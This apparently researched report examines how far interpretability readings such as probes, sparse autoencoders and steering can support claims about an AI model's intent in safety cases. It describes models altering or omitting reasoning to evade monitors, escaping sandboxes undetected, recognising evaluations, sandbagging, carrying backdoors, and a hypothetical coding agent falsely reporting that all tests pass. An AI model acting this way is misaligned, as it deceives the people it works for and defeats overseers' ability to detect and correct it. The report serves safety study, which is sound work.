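# From internal readings to claims about intent: how reliable are chains of inference in AI safety cases built on interpretability?

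## Safety cases, internal readings and the five inferences between them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Developers of nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars write them, usually before a decision to build, license or deploy, and someone else reviews them. The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal ones in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) attributes their spread to other industries to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Assurance in sectors such as energy and transport had mostly meant obeying design rules, and the accidents made people doubt that this was enough. Reviewers of a safety case presume that the system is unsafe until the developer's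 argument convinces them otherwise.

A safety case has three parts. The claims are statements about the system, arranged in a hierarchy under one top claim. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the top claim is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. The evidence is anything relevant to the claims, such as test results, expert reports and logs. The argument is the reasoning for why the claims are true if the evidence is sound. Buhl and colleagues count four components, because they list separately the objectives, which define "safe enough", and the scope, which sets the conditions under which the case holds. Both can be included in the top claim. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work,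 though most practitioners think they do.

AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

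A developer can simply argue that a weak model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once that stops being true, the developer has to argue either that safeguards would stop the model or that the model will not use its abilities to do serious harm. The second claim is about what the model is disposed to do, and perhaps what it intends, so testing its abilities does not settle it.

### Why developers are looking inside the model

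Evidence about what a model is trying to do can come from its actions, from its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers), or from the numbers it computes along the way. Developers have relied heavily on the chain of thought because a person or another model can read it, but this source is getting worse. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, forecasts how the means of overseeing AI might erode, based partly on 25 expert interviews. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports from AISI's testing that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

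OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats two separate abilities as rough proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. The first is the ability to solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning, which grows as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. The second is the ability to shape its written reasoning on request, which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can strengthen.

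Both abilities have improved greatly in a short time. AISI measured the first, solving problems without written working, using mathematics problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its findings, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports OpenAI's own tests of the second, the ability to shape reasoning. When its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens (word-pieces) long, Astra followed instructions to alter it in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks, at the highest reasoning settings, contained no reasoning text at all.

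Monitoring actions alone does not make up for the loss. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) while a monitor checked their actions but had no access to their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

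The tests of altered reasoning used explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models alter their reasoning unprompted. Models still struggle to keep something out of their reasoning over tens of thousands of words, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour needs long reasoning or is hard to hide. But a developer who wants a safety case to last through several more generations of models has reason to look for other evidence.

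OpenAI already uses probes on a model's internal activity as the first step in its monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the whole transcript. In November 2026, OpenAI also signed an agreement with Goodfire, a company that specialises in analysing model internals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, with monitoring training runs as one of their main tasks. A probe can be wrong fairly often if it only selects transcripts for closer review, but it must be more reliable if a safety case uses its readings as evidence of what a model intends.

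### What the instruments read

A language model passes each token of text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, often several thousand long, called the token's activation at that layer. Training produced whatever values helped the model predict text and earn rewards, and nobody assigned them a meaning.

Researchers first tried to interpret single neurons, reading one number at a time. This mostly failed because neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several different things (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Current methods instead look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers. A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for a concept. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of finding one. A researcher can start with a concept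 and search the network for something that matches it, or break the network into parts and work out what each part does.

Probes belong to the first approach. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations. To build one for deception, they collect texts that they have labelled honest or deceptive, run the model on them and record the activation *h* at a chosen layer. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

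*s* = *w* · *h* + *b* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

comes out high on the deceptive texts and low on the honest ones. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. With only three numbers in the activation, say *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), weights *w* = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and *b* = −0.5, the score is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, and the formula gives about 0.77. It is tempting to read this as a 77% chance that the model is deceiving someone. At most it estimates how likely a text with this activation would be to carry the label "deceptive", if it came from the same mix of texts as the training set. The word "deception" enters through the labels that people chose, and nothing in the arithmetic ties it to the model's aims.

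The second approach needs no labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a very large set. It first computes a strength *f*ᵢ for each of perhaps a million features, nearly all of them zero on any given token. It then adds up the directions *d*ᵢ of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, to get an approximation *ĥ* of the original activation. In the classic version, training minimises

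‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …),

where the first term penalises poor rebuilding, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. (The strengths are never negative, so their sum works as a penalty.) What comes out is a dictionary of directions without names. Since no one can read a million of them by hand, researchers use automatic labelling: they show a language model the passages on which a feature is most active and have it write a description, such as "claims to have finished work". They can check the description by having another model predict, from the description alone, where the feature will be active.

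*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA uses one language model to describe an activation in text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text. Researchers train the two models together to make the rebuilt activation close to the original, then read the text as an account of what the activation contains.

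These tools only read the model's internal state. To learn what a direction does, researchers change the activation along it and let the model continue. Steering adds the direction to the activation, giving *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the activation's component along *d* and leaves the rest unchanged. If *d* has length one, the new activation is *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*. If the output changes, the direction had some influence on it, at least under that intervention. Researchers often combine these techniques, and a hypothetical safety case that Anthropic sketched in 2024 uses automatic labelling, steering and the deactivation of features in a single argument.

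### From a high score to a verdict on intent

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, to repair a fault in its billing software. After an hour of work, the agent tells the engineer in charge that "all tests pass". A "deception" probe returns 0.97 on those words, above the alarm threshold of 0.90. The engineer concludes that the agent meant to mislead the company about the tests, and that nobody should let this model change code without review.

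Five inferences, or links, lead from the number to that conclusion: measurement, identity, causal role, attribution and deployment. This report uses the division to make the chain easier to explain. It is not a standard scheme in the field, and other divisions would also work. Separating the links is useful because different experiments provide evidence about different links, so a reader can ask which link a given result supports.

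Measurement is the inference that the score carries information about the label. In sessions like this one, deceptive messages should tend to score higher than honest ones. But the company may have trained its probe on short chat answers, while the agent's message comes at the end of a long transcript full of error traces and terminal output. If such text raises every score, an honest "all tests pass" would also have set off the alarm.

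Even if the score separates false reports from true ones, the direction might represent something other than deception, because deceptive texts differ from honest ones in many ways at once. The question of identity is whether the direction represents what it is labelled as representing. For example, an agent might count two timed-out tests as passes while doubting whether it should. The report would be false and the score high, but the direction would be tracking doubt. This error is easy to miss because the probe would still work quite well here as an alarm for bad reports.

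The next link is causal role, meaning that the direction has to drive the behaviour. A model can compute a quantity that later layers barely use. Perhaps the agent wrote "all tests pass" because the company's template requires a status line and an old log in the folder contained those words. If the engineer ablates the direction, reruns the agent from the same point and gets the same sentence, the deception direction played no part in producing it. Sharkey and colleagues list this as an open problem with probes, which detect correlations in the activations rather than causal variables.

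Attribution is the step from "this concept is active and matters" to "the model itself believes or intends this". It can fail even when the earlier steps are correct. For example, the agent might have found a code comment in which a former employee admitted to faking test results. It therefore distrusted the old results, reran the whole suite, and truthfully reported that all tests pass. The direction does represent deception, and it did affect the behaviour, since without it the agent would have skipped the rerun and reported something else. But the deception was by the former employee, and a reading that shows only that deception is present can't identify who is deceiving whom.

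The last inference, deployment, goes from a finding about the model to a conclusion about whether it is safe to use. Suppose the engineer is right this time and the agent did mean to mislead. The developer retrains the model, runs it on five hundred test projects, and clears it for customers' code after the probe raises no alarm. If the model can tell test projects from real ones, the lack of alarms is evidence about how it behaves in tests and little else. Researchers say a model has evaluation awareness when it represents that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. This is common in current models. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

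In this last step, the developer infers from a low score that deceptive intent is absent. A safety case usually has to rely on this kind of inference, since its top claim is that something bad will not happen. The inference is harder to justify than the engineer's verdict from a high score, which requires that few things besides deceptive intent raise the score. The developer needs deceptive intent to almost never leave the score low, even in forms that nobody thought to put in the training texts. A probe can meet the engineer's requirement well and still fail the developer's badly.

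## Published safety arguments that rest on model internals

The fullest published safety argument based on model internals is a sketch by Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic posted it in November 2024 as the first of three ways a developer might argue that a very capable model is safe. Everything in it is hypothetical, including the experimental results, which Grosse assumes are favorable. Even so, Grosse writes that none of the three sketches fully deals with the risk. The first is still useful because it spells out what a developer would have to show at each step.

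Grosse imagines a developer whose tests can't rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe or cheat on the tests themselves. The safety case has to exclude three kinds of sabotage. The model might work against the organisation that uses it, for example by planting subtle flaws in software or writing misleading summaries of experiments. It might hide its abilities or motives during testing. Or it might undermine oversight by corrupting the safety work it does for the developer, such as monitoring other models.

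### From features to an alarm

The main claim, C1.1, is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without setting off an alarm, which responds to the model's features and leads people to analyse the session in detail. If sabotage always sets off the alarm, a silent alarm means that there was no sabotage, which is the inference a safety case needs to draw from a low score. C1.1 rests on a subclaim, C1.1.1, that the developer's method of finding features is good enough to detect, with high probability, any worrying pattern of reasoning that occurs consistently enough to cause a bad outcome. C1.1 extends this claim about measurement to deployment.

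To build the alarm, the developer trains a sparse autoencoder, or something similar, on every layer of the model. Researchers list human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. They look for matching features by using automatic labelling, and by instructing or steering the model to misbehave and seeing which features become active. The labelling model has to be a weaker one that raised no concern in sabotage tests, because an untrustworthy labeller could give a dangerous feature a harmless name. Grosse concedes that the subtlest features might need a labeller strong enough to be a threat itself, which would lead to an infinite regress.

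In step S1.2, people then sort the candidates by hand into two groups. "Deception" is a feature of moderate concern, because a single activation means little but frequent activation in one context may indicate a problem. "Intent to carry out a harmful plan" is a feature of high concern, which should activate so rarely in harmless use that one activation justifies ending the session. Most of the evidence for what a feature represents comes from this part of the work. The developer relies on the feature's label, the text that activates it, and the prompting and steering experiments.

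The monitoring step, M1.1, sets a rule for each of the two groups of features. When a feature of moderate concern is active, the system alerts the user and, with the user's permission, logs the text for analysis. When a feature of high concern is active, the system ends the session, and researchers study the transcript if privacy agreements allow it. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. The withdrawal rule works only if false alarms are very rare. If the model handles a hundred million sessions and the developer would accept five false alarms, the high-concern features can misfire in at most one session in twenty million.

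Under M1.3, the developer never uses the features in training. If training penalised activity in the "deception" feature, the model could reduce the penalty by deceiving people less, or by representing deception in a way the feature misses. The feature would become less active in both cases, so M1.3 protects the measurement link by ruling out this kind of training. Grosse argues that a model that has never received a training signal from the features has no incentive to suppress them, and that working out how to do so without a signal would take abilities well beyond what is plausible. The drawback is that the developer couldn't train on the features even if doing so turned out to be useful. Grosse thinks a weaker version of the rule might be enough.

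A developer needs a different method for a model that hides its abilities or motives during tests. The developer first looks for features related to whether the model treats a statement as true. It then runs each test twice, using a preamble to tell the model either that this is a test or that this is a real, unmonitored conversation. Each time, the developer steers the truth features so that the model behaves as if the preamble were true. In the hypothetical results, the model does no better on tests of ability when it treats the conversation as real, and it never uses an opportunity to misbehave. This evidence is directly relevant to deployment because it concerns what the model would do outside a test.

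The truth features need separate checks, which Grosse labels V1.3. Researchers look at when the features are active to test whether they represent truth. To test their causal role, researchers check whether steering the features changes the model's behaviour as a change of belief would. The method could still fail if steering produces activations so unusual that the model detects an anomaly or behaves abnormally, or if no feature is close enough to "truth" to steer.

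### Checking the alarm

In V1.1, the developer tests the alarm on three model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. The three are supposed to represent the most plausible forms of malign AI. If features found in the model before its final stages of training keep their meaning afterwards, the developer can look for the same features in organisms derived from that model. If their meaning shifts, researchers have to repeat the search on each organism, without using knowledge of how it was trained. The hypothetical results are the same either way. Some features of concern are active whenever an organism misbehaves and inactive in harmless situations, which supports measurement. Switching them off stops the harmful behaviour, which supports a causal role.

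Three organisms are a small sample. If each were a random draw from all the ways a model could be malign, an alarm that misses 30% of those ways would still catch all three about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34), and an alarm that misses half would catch all three one time in eight. The organisms also aren't random draws, because researchers can only build the kinds of misalignment that they have thought of and know how to produce.

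V1.2 deals with features that the autoencoder might never have learned. Grosse's hard case is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave in one specific context and that someone planted by tampering with the training data. The developer estimates how many examples it takes to plant a backdoor, and how often a pattern has to appear before the autoencoder learns a feature for it. If these numbers were 500 and 50 (Grosse gives no figures), a random tenth of the training data would contain about 50 of the 500 examples, so the autoencoder would have to see somewhat more than a tenth. Grosse expects accidental misalignment to need more examples than a deliberate backdoor, which would make it easier to catch. The developer can measure these quantities, but Grosse doubts that the experiment would give usable numbers, since the autoencoder might need an unreasonably large amount of data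 or number of features.

In the last check, V1.4, a red team tries to produce a misaligned model that misbehaves in some specific context and escapes detection, and a blue team runs the whole procedure on that model. The red team knows the procedure but cannot access the particular features, and it must plausibly explain how such a flaw could arise in training. In the hypothetical results, the blue team catches every model.

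This game comes closest to testing the chain as a whole, and Grosse describes it as the backstop for the entire case. But it is hard to say what would count as passing. If the red team wins one round and the blue team then improves its methods and wins all the others, the methods may now work, or the blue team may have tuned them to the few kinds of organism the red team can make. The rules about plausible stories could also give either team an advantage.

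### Relying on features without assuming they are real

In Grosse's argument, the developer claims only that reasoning of high concern always activates at least one feature of high concern. Grosse does not claim that the features correctly describe the model's computations, or even that the model reasons with a discrete set of features, because this would be hard to demonstrate. Similarly, people can rely on a smoke alarm without knowing which property of smoke it detects, provided that someone has tested it with enough kinds of fire.

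This choice makes the argument depend heavily on the model organisms. Without a good account of what a feature is and how the model uses it, a developer can only point to the alarm's record of successes, and can't explain why it should also work on a model unlike any of the organisms. Grosse admits that real misalignment may arise through different mechanisms from those in the organisms. Grosse also thinks that the alarm probably works in practice only if a consistent set of directions, or of circuits built from them, explains the model's reasoning well, and writes that nobody knows how far this condition holds. The model's representations might also change during a long session, and it might then reason strategically in ways that the features no longer detect.

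None of the numbered steps gives evidence for attribution. Grosse expects the feature "intent to carry out a harmful plan" to be active when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, and suspects that this may be hard to tell apart from a model considering a harmful plan of its own. People often ask language models to write villains, so at a tolerance of one session in twenty million this problem alone could force the developer to withdraw the model. In the sketch, researchers read the transcript after an alarm and work out whose intent the feature reflects, which they can't do where customers have a guarantee of privacy. Grosse considers that acceptable because sabotage of the organisation and of oversight is mostly a danger inside the developer's own company, where researchers can read everything.

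### Two objections to the sketch

One reader of the sketch objected that C1.1 is too strong. The claim holds only if sabotage is impossible unless a known feature is active, and the evidence for this comes largely from ablation. Suppose a model organism inserts a security flaw into a program, but stops doing so once researchers remove the "harmful plan" feature. The feature was then necessary for that behaviour in that organism, but another model might do the same thing through an unknown combination of features, a feature the autoencoder missed, or a process that features don't describe well. The reader expected the evidence to weaken as models improve, since more capable models will presumably find more ways to commit sabotage.

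Another reader defended a weaker version of the claim. Suppose researchers find, with very little tuning on the cases involved, a feature that is necessary for every case of misbehaviour in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms. The reader would then be more than about 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming model of the kind Grosse imagines. Together with convincing proof of guilt and a shutdown, that would cut the risk to less than a fifth. But the reader doubted that researchers would find such a feature, and worried about false alarms. A stranger possibility was that the model organisms might cooperate to pass all their misbehaviour through one feature so that researchers would come to trust it.

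An alarm that catches four in five attempts would be very useful, but it falls far short of establishing C1.1, the claim that the model cannot commit sabotage unnoticed. The defence replaces this claim of near-impossibility with an estimate of how much the alarm lowers the risk.

Another objection is that the developer may struggle to find features of high concern. An autoencoder learns only features that are active on some of the text it is trained on, but M1.1 requires these features to be almost never active in normal use, which will therefore supply almost no examples of them. The developer could learn the features from the model before safety training, or from records of harmful behaviour that the model did not produce. It could also prompt the model to behave badly, but a safe model ought to refuse catastrophic requests even when told to comply. In each case, the developer has to hope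 that the features will also be active during real misbehaviour in deployment.

Features of moderate concern are easier to find, because models deceive in harmless settings. A model might lie while role-playing a dishonest car salesman or playing a party game. The same feature might also be active when the model vouches for code it has tampered with, but that would need testing too.

Grosse agreed that finding features of high concern is an open problem, and replied that single features might never be specific enough, in which case the developer could use a rule that combines several. For example, the alarm might go off when the feature for intending harm is active and the features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not. This would help avoid false alarms when the model writes about a character such as Voldemort. But the developer would also have to check what the second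 set of features represents, and the rule would miss a model that represented its own plan as part of a story.

### The case for modest expectations

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that no amount of checking is likely to make evidence from model internals highly reliable. He was discussing systems much more intelligent than people, and by high reliability he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He was responding to a common argument that developers must look inside a model to be sure it isn't deceiving them, because a deceptive model can say whatever they want to hear but would have much more trouble faking its internal computations. Nanda had once accepted this argument, but he replied that people who make it hold behavioural tests to a standard that internal methods don't meet either.

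Some of Nanda's reasons concern the tools. Autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly and miss things, and researchers have no independent record of a model's computations to check their interpretations against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules and half-learned habits alongside the parts researchers can interpret. Nanda guessed that deception belongs to the interpretable parts, but he wasn't sure. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that particular tools can't read.

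His argument about proving a negative bears most directly on C1.1. If researchers find a mechanism for deception, they can study and test it, but if they find none, they may have missed it. It isn't clear whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model before finding none was meaningful evidence that none exists. Nanda was therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out. He was not very confident in the overall forecast, and he made an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI systems do interpretability research, because he didn't feel he could predict what they would find.

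Nanda nonetheless wanted developers to use these methods as one layer of defence among several. Probes take little enough compute to serve as a first filter, as they already do at OpenAI. A probe that is no more accurate than the other monitors can still be worth adding if it makes different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 20% of attempts, both will miss only 4% when their errors are unrelated, but the full 20% when they fail on the same attempts. Nanda also thought internal methods could help in testing and in investigating strange behaviour. Steering might make a model behave as if a test were a real situation, and researchers might use a feature to form an explanation that they can then check by other means.

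### What real risk reports ask of internal evidence

Anthropic's reports on its actual models rely much less on internal evidence than Grosse's sketch does. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) judged the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not negligible. It argued that the model was unreliable on highly complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

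In the argument about reliability, evidence from internals is a fallback. A model could fake unreliability by underperforming on purpose. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 had done this, partly because the model fitted a trend of gradual improvement across similar earlier models. If there had been no such models, Anthropic would have hoped to rely somewhat more on evidence from Opus 4's internals.

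Bowman explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that Anthropic's researchers had originally planned a tidier case built on three largely independent arguments: the model is too weak to commit catastrophic sabotage, it does not intend to, and people would notice and stop it if it tried. Interpretability might have contributed to the argument about intent. On capability, however, the models of the time could already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. The argument about intent almost worked, but the researchers could not rule out rare failures in which some context makes a model act out of character. And no leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to make a compelling case that it would catch sabotage.

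The published report instead makes a few dozen smaller claims and applies them to nine specific routes to catastrophe. Bowman said this work had shown where one interpretability method, which the company had not been prioritizing, could make part of the case much stronger. He also said Anthropic calls the document a risk report because "safety case" suggests, in other fields, assessment methods grounded in decades of experience and failure statistics, which AI safety does not yet have.

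By February 2026, Anthropic had begun to state what problems its investigations of model internals could be expected to find. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks on an open-ended examination of Claude Opus 4.6. In its risk report on that model, Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that such work would have caught misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts, but did not think it likely to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers hadn't studied. C1.1.1 is much broader, since it covers any worrying pattern consistent enough to do damage. That could include a model that misbehaves only when it sees one particular kind of file, which several person-weeks of examination could miss.

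In the February report, Anthropic also used its knowledge of internals to make behavioural tests more informative. It ran most of the evaluations its argument depended on both with and without steering to suppress features that might lead the model to believe it is being tested. Here the company drew its conclusion from the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) applies the same approach to Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged the overall risk from this model to be very low, but higher than for its predecessors. To deal with evaluation awareness, it relied mainly on records of real use by its own staff, where there is no test to recognise, and secondarily on steering. It concluded from the two together that evaluation awareness was unlikely to undermine its assessment. It acknowledged that it had not used steering in its most realistic audits and had no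 direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it takes a situation to be real.

The April report relies less on direct examination of internals. When Anthropic considers whether its earlier models might have been hiding bad intentions, it bases its answer mainly on their limited ability to act covertly. It adds that it is "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models.

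Several steps of the 2024 sketch have counterparts in this report. In line with M1.3, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview against any monitor that reads activations. By mistake, however, the code that assigns rewards could see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The counterpart of M1.1 is a text monitor, the company's main monitoring system for internal use. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads what Mythos Preview writes, and researchers review about 50 of the most worrying sessions by hand each week. Unlike Grosse's blue team, which catches every misaligned model, Anthropic's audit missed the model organism in the latest of its four exercises, although the company's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour.

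OpenAI is about to have outsiders examine a similar argument. Under an agreement signed in November 2026, six people from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, will work inside the company for four months. They will look for subversion, where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims they will assess: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

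Two of these claims, about evaluations and internal use, are that nobody has found any subversion. They are evidence against subversion only to the extent that it would be visible, so they depend on the claim about detectable reasoning, much as C1.1 depends on C1.1.1. The wording of that claim doesn't require detection to come from features, and a readable chain of thought would also satisfy it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will receive relevant code and data, training-run results with any available reasoning text, and the ability to query intermediate versions of models. Goodfire is responsible for analysing internals, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. If written reasoning keeps getting less informative, the claim about detectable reasoning may come to depend on internal readings.

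UA.News reports that OpenAI can limit how much of the evidence Apollo makes public, so outside readers may not be able to judge it for themselves. Apollo can still publish its own conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable.

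## How confidence passes along a chain, and when the chain is circular

OpenAI's claims that nobody has found subversion in its models depend on its claim that subversive reasoning would be detectable. Such dependencies are easy to miss in prose, so safety engineers draw their arguments as diagrams, with each claim in a box and arrows from whatever supports it. A reviewer can then trace which claims would lose support if a given one were false, though drawing the argument doesn't make it stronger.

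### How engineers write an argument down

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reports that most writing on assurance arguments draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin separated the facts cited in an argument from the warrant, the general rule that permits the step from those facts to the conclusion. In the billing example, the fact is the score of 0.97 and the conclusion is that the agent meant to mislead the company. The warrant would be something like "a score above 0.90 on a status report usually means that the agent intends to deceive the reader". The warrant needs support of its own, which Toulmin called backing. He also left room for a rebuttal, a condition under which the rule doesn't apply. Here, the condition might be that the transcript is so full of error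 messages that every score in it rises.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw such arguments as charts. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) defines its elements: goals are claims, strategies explain how a claim follows from the claims below it, solutions refer to evidence, and context boxes record the conditions under which a claim holds. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation by 2014.

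A similar notation, claims-arguments-evidence, is the basis of Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for systems such as flight controls and nuclear reactors. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they require every step of reasoning to be deductive, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. If the subclaims only suggest that the claim is true, they argue, either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing. The missing subclaim is often a condition for the step to work, which they call a side-claim. For instance, an argument that deals with hazards one by one needs the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete.

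Bloomfield and Rushby also use evidence in two steps. It first supports a claim about something measured, such as "the probe gave 0.97 on these words", which then supports a useful claim, such as "the agent meant to mislead". They illustrate the gap between the two with an example from the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald advised the US Army Air Force to armour the engines of its aircraft, although returning planes had only 1.11 bullet holes per square foot there, compared with 1.73 in the fuselage. He reasoned that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back to be counted. A developer that tests its probe only on lies that were discovered has a similarly biased sample, because it leaves out the lies that went unnoticed.

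The diagram can also include defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its support might fail. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) mentions two kinds, rebutting and undercutting. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as a log showing that every test passed. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt only the support. For example, the engineer might discover that in sessions this long, the probe also gives 0.97 to honest reports.

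In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can attach a defeater to any box. The affected claim and every claim that rests on it then count as unsupported. If an investigation confirms the defeater, the developer has to change the argument or the system. If the defeater is mistaken, the developer refutes it and can keep the exchange on file. The developer may also accept it as a residual doubt, but only after showing that the risk is negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby use "unsupported" rather than "false" because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, the agent may have lied even if the probe was only reacting to error messages.

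The manifesto for the method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), presents actively searching for defeaters as a way to reduce confirmation bias. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend that some of the people searching come from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

### A pattern for arguments about interpretability

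Ward and Habli wrote a reusable GSN argument with blanks to fill in for each system. Its top claim is that a machine-learning model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context, and three claims support it. The first is that the interpretability method gives the required type of explanation and is faithful to how the model works. The second is that the explanation reaches the people who need it when and where they can use it. The third is that those people can understand its format.

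Ward and Habli's example is a system from Google DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease from scans of the retina. One neural network turns the scan into a map of the tissues, and a second network uses the map to make a diagnosis. Clinicians can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own reasoning. Ward and Habli count the map as faithful by definition because it is part of the system and not a later account of it, even though nobody has interpreted either network.

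A language model has no such bottleneck. It may produce its answer without using a given feature, so a developer has to show faithfulness by experiment. Ward and Habli warn that even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can mislead. It may miss what caused those outputs, several quite different explanations may fit equally well, and a small change in the input may produce a different explanation.

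For the billing agent, the pattern looks like this, with four of the five links from the first section in brackets and some defeaters added:

- Claim: the probe lets the engineer tell whether the agent meant to mislead the company about the tests.
  - Context: a long repair session on billing software; the engineer sees the score before accepting the code.
  - Strategy: argue separately about method, context and format.
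    - Claim: the method is right.
      - Claim: the score concerns the agent's own intent, and not just deception as a topic (attribution).
        - Evidence: none yet.
      - Claim: the score is faithful to what happens in the model.
        - Claim: false reports score higher than true ones in sessions like this (measurement).
          - Evidence: scores on past sessions where the company knows the test results.
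          - Defeater: the company trained the probe on short chat answers.
        - Claim: the direction represents deception (identity).
          - Evidence: scores on honest reports written under uncertainty.
          - Defeater: doubt alone may raise the score.
        - Claim: the direction affects what the agent reports (causal role).
          - Evidence: reruns of the session with the direction ablated.
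    - Claim: the score reaches the engineer in time to stop the code.
      - Evidence: records of when past alarms arrived.
    - Claim: the engineer understands the score.
      - Evidence: a trial in which engineers see the probe's error rates next to the number.

The pattern leaves out the deployment link because it covers only whether the model is interpretable. A wider safety case would need another branch to support the claim that an agent that raises no alarm on test projects will also be honest with customers. Attribution fits under the requirement for the right type of explanation, but the pattern includes no standard argument for it. The eye clinic did not need one because nobody there asks what the system intends.

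### What safety engineers object to

Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* with two other researchers. It criticises the safety cases that AI researchers have written so far, partly for their notation. In a published template for arguing that a model can't help with cyberattacks, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. This jumps from a measured claim to a useful one, because someone still has to explain why a set of failed attacks shows that no risk exists.

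The larger complaint is that these cases treat a model as safe because the developer has looked for problems and found none. The argument that an aircraft is safe relies on engineering decisions made throughout its development, as well as on tests. A safety case that doesn't rely on such decisions can become "paper safety", the paper's term for a document that rubber-stamps a conclusion already reached. The criticism applies especially to internal evidence, since a probe that raises no alarm is one more test that found nothing. It fits the 2024 sketch less well, because that argument depends on a development decision, the ban on training against the features.

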